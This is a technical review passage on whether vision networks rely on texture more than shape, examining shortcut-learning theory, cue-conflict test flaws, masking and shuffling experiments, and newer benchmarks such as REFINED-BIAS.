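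The proof assumes a fully connected, extremely wide network with two layers, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler curve. It also assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to the class average, unlike in the experiments, where the two classes overlap. The theorem establishes which cue has more influence but not by how much, and the difference may be small, since it appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity calculation. The paper's abstract describes shortcut learning as "a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures", but for deep networks the evidence comes from the experiments, not the proof.

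Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption that examples lie close together. They divide a network's output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, which the network learns at different speeds. The error in each pattern shrinks over time t as

remaining error = exp(−η λ t)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has twice the eigenvalue of another, its error will be down to 1% when the other's is still at 10%. In their analysis, the training examples form clusters, and patterns that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. If 95% of water birds appear in front of water, for example, the network learns the pattern for the background first.

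Learning a cue early doesn't have to make it dominant in the end, because the network could catch up on the others. Lim and colleagues find that it often doesn't catch up if the examples within a cluster vary. For clusters that lie at right angles to one another and one unit from the origin, the final weight of each pattern is

weight = π / (v + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and v is the variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster contains 90% of the examples and another 10%. When v is 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17, so the common pattern has nearly four times as much influence. When v is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, which is almost equal. Assuming tightly packed clusters can therefore hide an important source of bias.

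Lim and colleagues derive these results for linear networks, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues had found to be unbiased. The two findings are compatible because the groups measure different things. Lim and colleagues count all the influence of a common shortcut, including the part that makes predictions on the training data as accurate as possible. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues count only the influence beyond that part.

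Lim and colleagues also propose measuring a cue's availability in real datasets by comparing the labels the cue would assign with the patterns that the network's kernel favours most. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity portraits, shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct ones for a pretrained ResNet-18. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. The measured availability of the patch increased as its width grew from 1 to 7 pixels.

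Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. The theory behind it covers linear or infinitely wide networks, and the measure can miss one shortcut when a stronger one is present. A cue with a larger signal also gets a larger eigenvalue but can end up with a smaller final weight, so a cue that the network learns faster doesn't always have more influence after training.

### From artificial cues to ImageNet textures

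Availability helps explain why the data and the architecture both affect texture bias. Availability depends on the image, because fur that covers a whole animal gives a network many chances to detect it. It also depends on the network, because a BagNet can't extract an arrangement of parts wider than its receptive field. In the same photograph, texture could therefore be the easier cue for one network and shape for another. This would fit the large gap in shape bias between AlexNet and VGG16.

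The training changes described earlier also fit this explanation. Random crops make outlines less predictive, blur and noise make fine texture less available, and restyling photographs as paintings makes texture less predictive. During training on ImageNet, texture match peaks long before shape match, as one would expect if texture were the more available cue.

Kayyam accepts that networks prefer cues that are easy to extract, and attributes this to their architecture, objective and optimisation. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues hold a similar position. The remaining disagreement is whether convolutional networks find texture easier to extract in general or only in certain images. On the Trifeature images, untrained networks already carried more information about shape than about texture, which is a problem for the general claim.

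These images also make it hard to explain texture bias by area alone. A square 128 pixels wide contains 16,384 pixels of texture, while a one-pixel-wide outline of it contains only 508. By that count, texture should have been much more available than shape, but it was harder to decode. Shape may have a larger footprint than its outline, since a network can also recognise an object from the area it fills. The size of that footprint is therefore hard to predict, even in a very simple image.

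This account applies to ImageNet only by analogy. The experiments that controlled availability used abstract numbers, coloured objects and backgrounds, and none put an object's shape in conflict with its own texture. They also do not measure how well shape and texture predict the label in ImageNet. Without such measurements, the explanation can become circular, since texture may be called the more available cue only because networks use it.

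Applying Lim and colleagues' measure to ImageNet wouldn't immediately solve this, because the measure needs a separate set of labels for each cue. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the texture both indicate "cat", so the two sets would be nearly identical. A BagNet's answers could serve as the texture labels, but they also depend on small object parts. Cue-conflict images have separate labels for shape and texture, but they differ from photographs in other ways that could make texture more available.

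## Whether the test itself creates the texture bias

In a cue-conflict image, style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the whole frame, including the background, whereas the fur in a photograph of a cat ends at the cat's edge. The experiments with coloured circles and squares showed that networks rely more on a cue that covers a larger area, so they might follow texture in cue-conflict images mainly because it covers so much of the frame. Burgert and colleagues argue that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have no inherent texture bias, and that the networks in the original experiment may have been responding largely to small pieces of shape.

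### What cue-conflict images contain

The "texture" in a cue-conflict image also includes some shape and colour. Style transfer copies the mix of patterns that a trained network detects in a photograph, and some of those patterns are parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with a "chair" texture, which includes pieces of chair outlines as well as the chairs' colour. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised one of those pieces by its shape, but the test counts this as a texture answer. The test also has no separate score for colour.

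Kim and colleagues checked for this kind of leakage by comparing which classes networks recognised easily under different conditions. If the shape cue in cue-conflict images represented shape well, the classes that are easy to recognise from it should also be easy to recognise from silhouettes and edge drawings. This held for edge drawings but not for silhouettes, which suggests that the cue carries contours better than overall form. Classes that were easy to recognise from the texture cue also tended to be easy to recognise from shape, as one would expect if some shape had leaked into the texture cue.

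The test may also push people towards shape. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, so people may often choose the shape because they can't identify the texture. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which could have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. People in that experiment favoured shape even when told to choose the texture, but this doesn't answer the objection, because they were still given the same icons and hard-to-identify textures.

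### Removing texture from the background

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake tested the effect of the background in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They laid a white mask over everything outside the object and made it more opaque in six steps, from invisible to solid white. At each step they gave a network three images: a reference, one with the same shape, and one with the same texture. They counted the network's choice as whichever of the last two had features more similar to the reference's.

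An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape only about 2% of the time with the full background texture, and slightly more than half the time with a white background. Two transformers, and a convolutional network trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera, chose the shape 70% to 80% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained with DINO did so close to 100% of the time. The researchers also tested the supervised networks with the original procedure, which is based on class probabilities, and found a very similar pattern.

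Part of this effect could come from how the images line up. The shape match had exactly the same outline as the reference, in the same place, and even an untrained ResNet-50 chose it most of the time. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. All the networks still chose shape more often than texture, though by varying margins. With unfamiliar shapes filled with unfamiliar textures, however, shape choices became less common, and some networks mostly chose texture when the objects were large. A larger object shows more of its texture, which fits the idea that area matters.

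In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on similar masked images. Removing the background texture from the test images consistently raised the shape bias score, by about as much as training a network on restyled photographs does.

A white mask removes texture, but it also gives the object a perfectly clean outline, which makes the shape easier to see than in the original image. The content inside the outline matters too. Earlier experiments that filled a silhouette with a piece of another photograph still found a preference for texture, perhaps because the filling erased the object's inner contours and introduced recognisable parts of something else. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*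 that many tests concentrate on the outer contour, although inner contours and shading also convey shape.

The background therefore explains much of ResNet-50's extreme score, but without it the network still chooses texture about as often as shape. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time even with the background texture present. Even if the icons inflated that figure, people seem able to disregard texture that doesn't belong to the object, and the networks don't. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background, which would be a different fault from preferring texture.

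### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicts between cues. They took 50 photographs for each of the sixteen everyday classes and weakened one cue at a time, using the same smoothing, greyscale and shuffling as in their comparison of everyday, medical and satellite images. They treat shuffling on a 3 by 3 grid as a test of global shape (the object's overall outline) and shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid as a test of local shape (parts such as a head or a wheel).

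Twenty people took the same test. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then either chose from a list of class names instead of icons or clicked "not clear". The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| | Global shape shuffled | Local shape shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
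| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a recent convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, with a ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

This is the best argument that there is little texture bias to explain. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each piece, so a network that classified by texture alone should do well on shuffled images and badly on smoothed ones. The basic ResNet-50 did the reverse, keeping about 80% of its accuracy when smoothing removed texture but only 28% when finer shuffling scrambled local shape. The finer shuffling also reduced people's accuracy the most. A modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62% in the same architecture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that heavy reliance on local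 shape isn't built into convolution either.

Yet the same table shows that networks need texture much more than people do. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. Modern training reduced the network's loss to 13%. These results are consistent with the claim that networks depend on texture more than people do, but not with the claim that they depend on it more than on anything else.

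The choice of photographs also helped the network. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the ones that a trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and such images can lose much of their evidence before the answer changes. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average score after smoothing was only 62%, though telling apart so many classes is also harder. The scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%, matters less. Taking the most probable class instead raised the basic network's score on finely shuffled images from 28% to 36%, still far below its score on smoothed ones.

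### What the loss from shuffling means

The comparison between 80% and 28% is fair only if smoothing weakens texture about as much as shuffling weakens shape. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, on a scale where 1 means no loss. Smoothing left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Shuffling left all of the texture and only 0.18 of the shape. By their measure, shuffling weakened shape much more than smoothing weakened texture.

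A network could lose more from shuffling than from smoothing and still be texture-biased when texture and shape conflict. Suppose texture contributes 3 units of evidence for the right class and shape contributes 2.8, and the network needs 4 units to give that answer. Smoothing that removes half the texture evidence leaves 4.3 units, so the network is still right. Shuffling that removes four fifths of the shape evidence leaves about 3.6, so it fails. But if texture and shape point to different classes, the texture class has more evidence, 3 units to 2.8.

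Kayyam similarly objects that suppression removes neither cue completely, so the network may still be using what is left, and that being sensitive to the loss of shape is different from preferring shape when the cues compete. Kayyam accepts that texture in the background is a flaw in the original test, and recommends putting texture only on the object, against a neutral background. In Kayyam's experiment with squares and circles, which followed that design, the networks favoured texture under both kinds of test. But the images were tiny and artificial, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

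The figure of 0.18 for remaining shape shows that shuffling changed the layout, but it does not measure how much local shape survived. Burgert and colleagues calculated it by comparing edges at the same position before and after shuffling, so an eye that moves intact to another part of the image counts as lost, even though a network could still recognise it.

Shuffling also adds straight cuts where the pieces meet. To check whether the cuts alone confuse networks, Burgert and colleagues copied these boundaries, two pixels wide, onto unshuffled images. The table again gives the share of accuracy that remained.

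| Network | 4 × 4, lines only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, lines only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that the lines can't account for the whole loss. But the lines do account for a lot of it in the basic ResNet-50, which lost 46% of its accuracy from an 8 by 8 grid of lines and 93% from full shuffling. For the modern ResNet-50 and the coarser grid, the lines caused nearly all the loss. The lines also interrupt the object's contours a little, so some of this loss may still come from disrupting shape.

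Familiarity with cuts may explain part of the advantage of modern training as well. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling resembles some augmentations, such as Cutout. It also resembles CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, so the network has to recognise interrupted objects next to straight edges. According to the training settings they list, four of their eight convolutional networks used CutMix. These kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy after fine shuffling, while the other four kept 22% to 42%. The networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the rise from 28% to 62% may not reflect a change in how the network uses shape.

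Some newer studies adjust or combine these tests. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) calibrates the suppression of shape and texture by how easily the classes can be told apart, which could make the losses from removing each easier to compare. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests the same group of ResNet-34s on cue-conflict images, images without colour or texture, and shuffled patches.

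### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a test, REFINED-BIAS, that shows each cue on its own. For shape, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. The test covers ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, with 300 source photographs per class. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, so both cues are much clearer than in cue-conflict images.

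The shape and texture scores are the rank-based ones from the comparison of receptive fields, so an hourglass scores 0.5 if "hourglass" is the network's second choice and 0.01 if it is the hundredth. Kim and colleagues combine the two averages into a ratio:

shape preference = shape score / (shape score + texture score)

They applied both tests to 32 ResNet-50s. One was a baseline trained with random crops as its only augmentation, and the others fell into five groups according to what else their training included. The table shows averages of the scores they list for the individual networks.

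| Training | Networks | Shape bias, cue-conflict | Shape preference, new test | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Texture distortion | 5 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Shape augmentation | 3 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Mixed augmentation | 8 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Contrastive training | 3 | 24% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial training | 12 | 52% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

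Texture distortion, which degrades surface detail (for example, by imitating the blur of a poor lens), significantly raised the preference for shape on both tests. Shape augmentation, which includes training on restyled photographs, raised the average preference for shape on both tests, but the increase was significant only on the new one.

Mixed augmentation, such as CutMix, combines pairs of photographs or hides parts of them. The eight networks trained with it had much higher shape scores than the baseline, and higher texture scores too. They leaned towards shape on the new test, whereas on cue-conflict images all eight were slightly but significantly more texture-biased than the baseline. Whether this training appears to favour shape therefore depends on the test.

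Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network. On cue-conflict images it had the largest effect of all, with shape bias ranging from 27% to 74% depending on the strength of the changes. On the new test it had no significant effect on preference, and the network with 74% shape bias had a shape score of only 0.43, below the baseline. Kim and colleagues treat the cue-conflict result as a failure of the old test, since adversarial training isn't meant to teach shape. That conclusion may be premature, because training could change which cue the network follows when the two conflict without making it better at recognising either cue alone.

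Other kinds of damage can raise shape bias. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' weights at lower precision, shape bias on cue-conflict images rose, but accuracy fell and both scores on the new test got worse. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) still uses shape bias to compare networks with people, but notes that the measure doesn't account for overall accuracy.

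### How far to trust the new test

The new test never shows shape and texture in the same image, so it measures something slightly different from a preference. VGG-16, for example, does better than AlexNet on isolated contours but follows texture more often when both cues are present. Kim and colleagues reply that testing each cue alone is a better way to judge preference than using images in which one cue may be unrecognisable. This is reasonable for finding out which cues a network can use, but less so for finding out what it does with a textured object.

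Their choice of classes also affects the result. When they repeated the comparison with classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four kinds of training they expected to favour shape had a significant effect. Adversarial training, which had shown no effect before, now had one (p = 0.006). A baseline score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that ResNet-50 gives shape and texture equal weight across ImageNet, because a different selection of classes could change the score.

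Kim and colleagues' reasoning is also somewhat circular. They judge a test by whether it shows more shape preference after training that ought to encourage shape. They report that two tests fail this check. Tartaglini and colleagues' test showed no significant effect for any of the five groups, and Burgert and colleagues' test showed that shape augmentation shifted networks towards texture. But if a test counts as valid because it agrees with these expectations, its results can't also be independent evidence that the expectations are right. The statistics are limited too, because Kim and colleagues compare every group with a single baseline network, so the p-values don't reflect how much that baseline might vary between training runs.

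### Which causes depend on the measure

The effect of degrading surface detail holds up best. Hermann and colleagues used colour distortion, blur and noise and found the effect on cue-conflict images, and the texture-distortion group shows it on both tests. The new scores also suggest that the effect involves real learning about shape, because that group's shape preference would still have been 0.55 instead of 0.56 if its texture score had stayed at the baseline level.

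However, the shape information the networks learn may be fairly local. Doshi and colleagues built pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both animals, which it can't do from the pieces alone. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs. ResNet-50 succeeded on 17%, and EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with captions, on 78%. BagNets, which process small squares of an image separately, succeeded on at most 5.5%.

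Training on restyled photographs, adversarial training and sparsity (keeping only the strongest responses) all raised shape bias in this study, but had little or no effect on anagram performance. Claims that these methods make a network better at recognizing overall form therefore depend heavily on the cue-conflict test. This weakens the sparsity result most, because it was some of the better evidence that changing a network's architecture could move it towards shape.

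The new test changes the evidence on labels less than it first appears to. Contrastive training raised shape preference significantly only on this test, but about two thirds of that rise comes from a lower texture score, and the augmentations could have caused the shift. Hermann and colleagues still provide the better evidence because they compared SimCLR with a supervised network that used the same augmentations. They found no sign that labels increase texture bias.

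Only some claims about architecture hold on both tests. BagNets rely overwhelmingly on texture by either measure, so very small receptive fields limit the use of shape. But the difference between AlexNet and VGG-16, one of the largest architectural effects in the older work, changes direction depending on whether the cues compete. AlexNet has the higher shape bias on cue-conflict images, while VGG-16 has the higher shape preference on the new test, at 0.45 against 0.39.

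Researchers have hardly used the newer tests to study random cropping. The networks trained with random and centre crops were tested on the same cue-conflict images, so a flaw in the images wouldn't necessarily produce a difference between the networks. But results for mixed augmentation and adversarial training show that the choice of test can change the size and even the direction of a training effect. Testing both kinds of network on images without background texture, and on contours and textures separately, would show whether random cropping weakens their use of shape or mainly makes them more responsive to texture that fills the frame.
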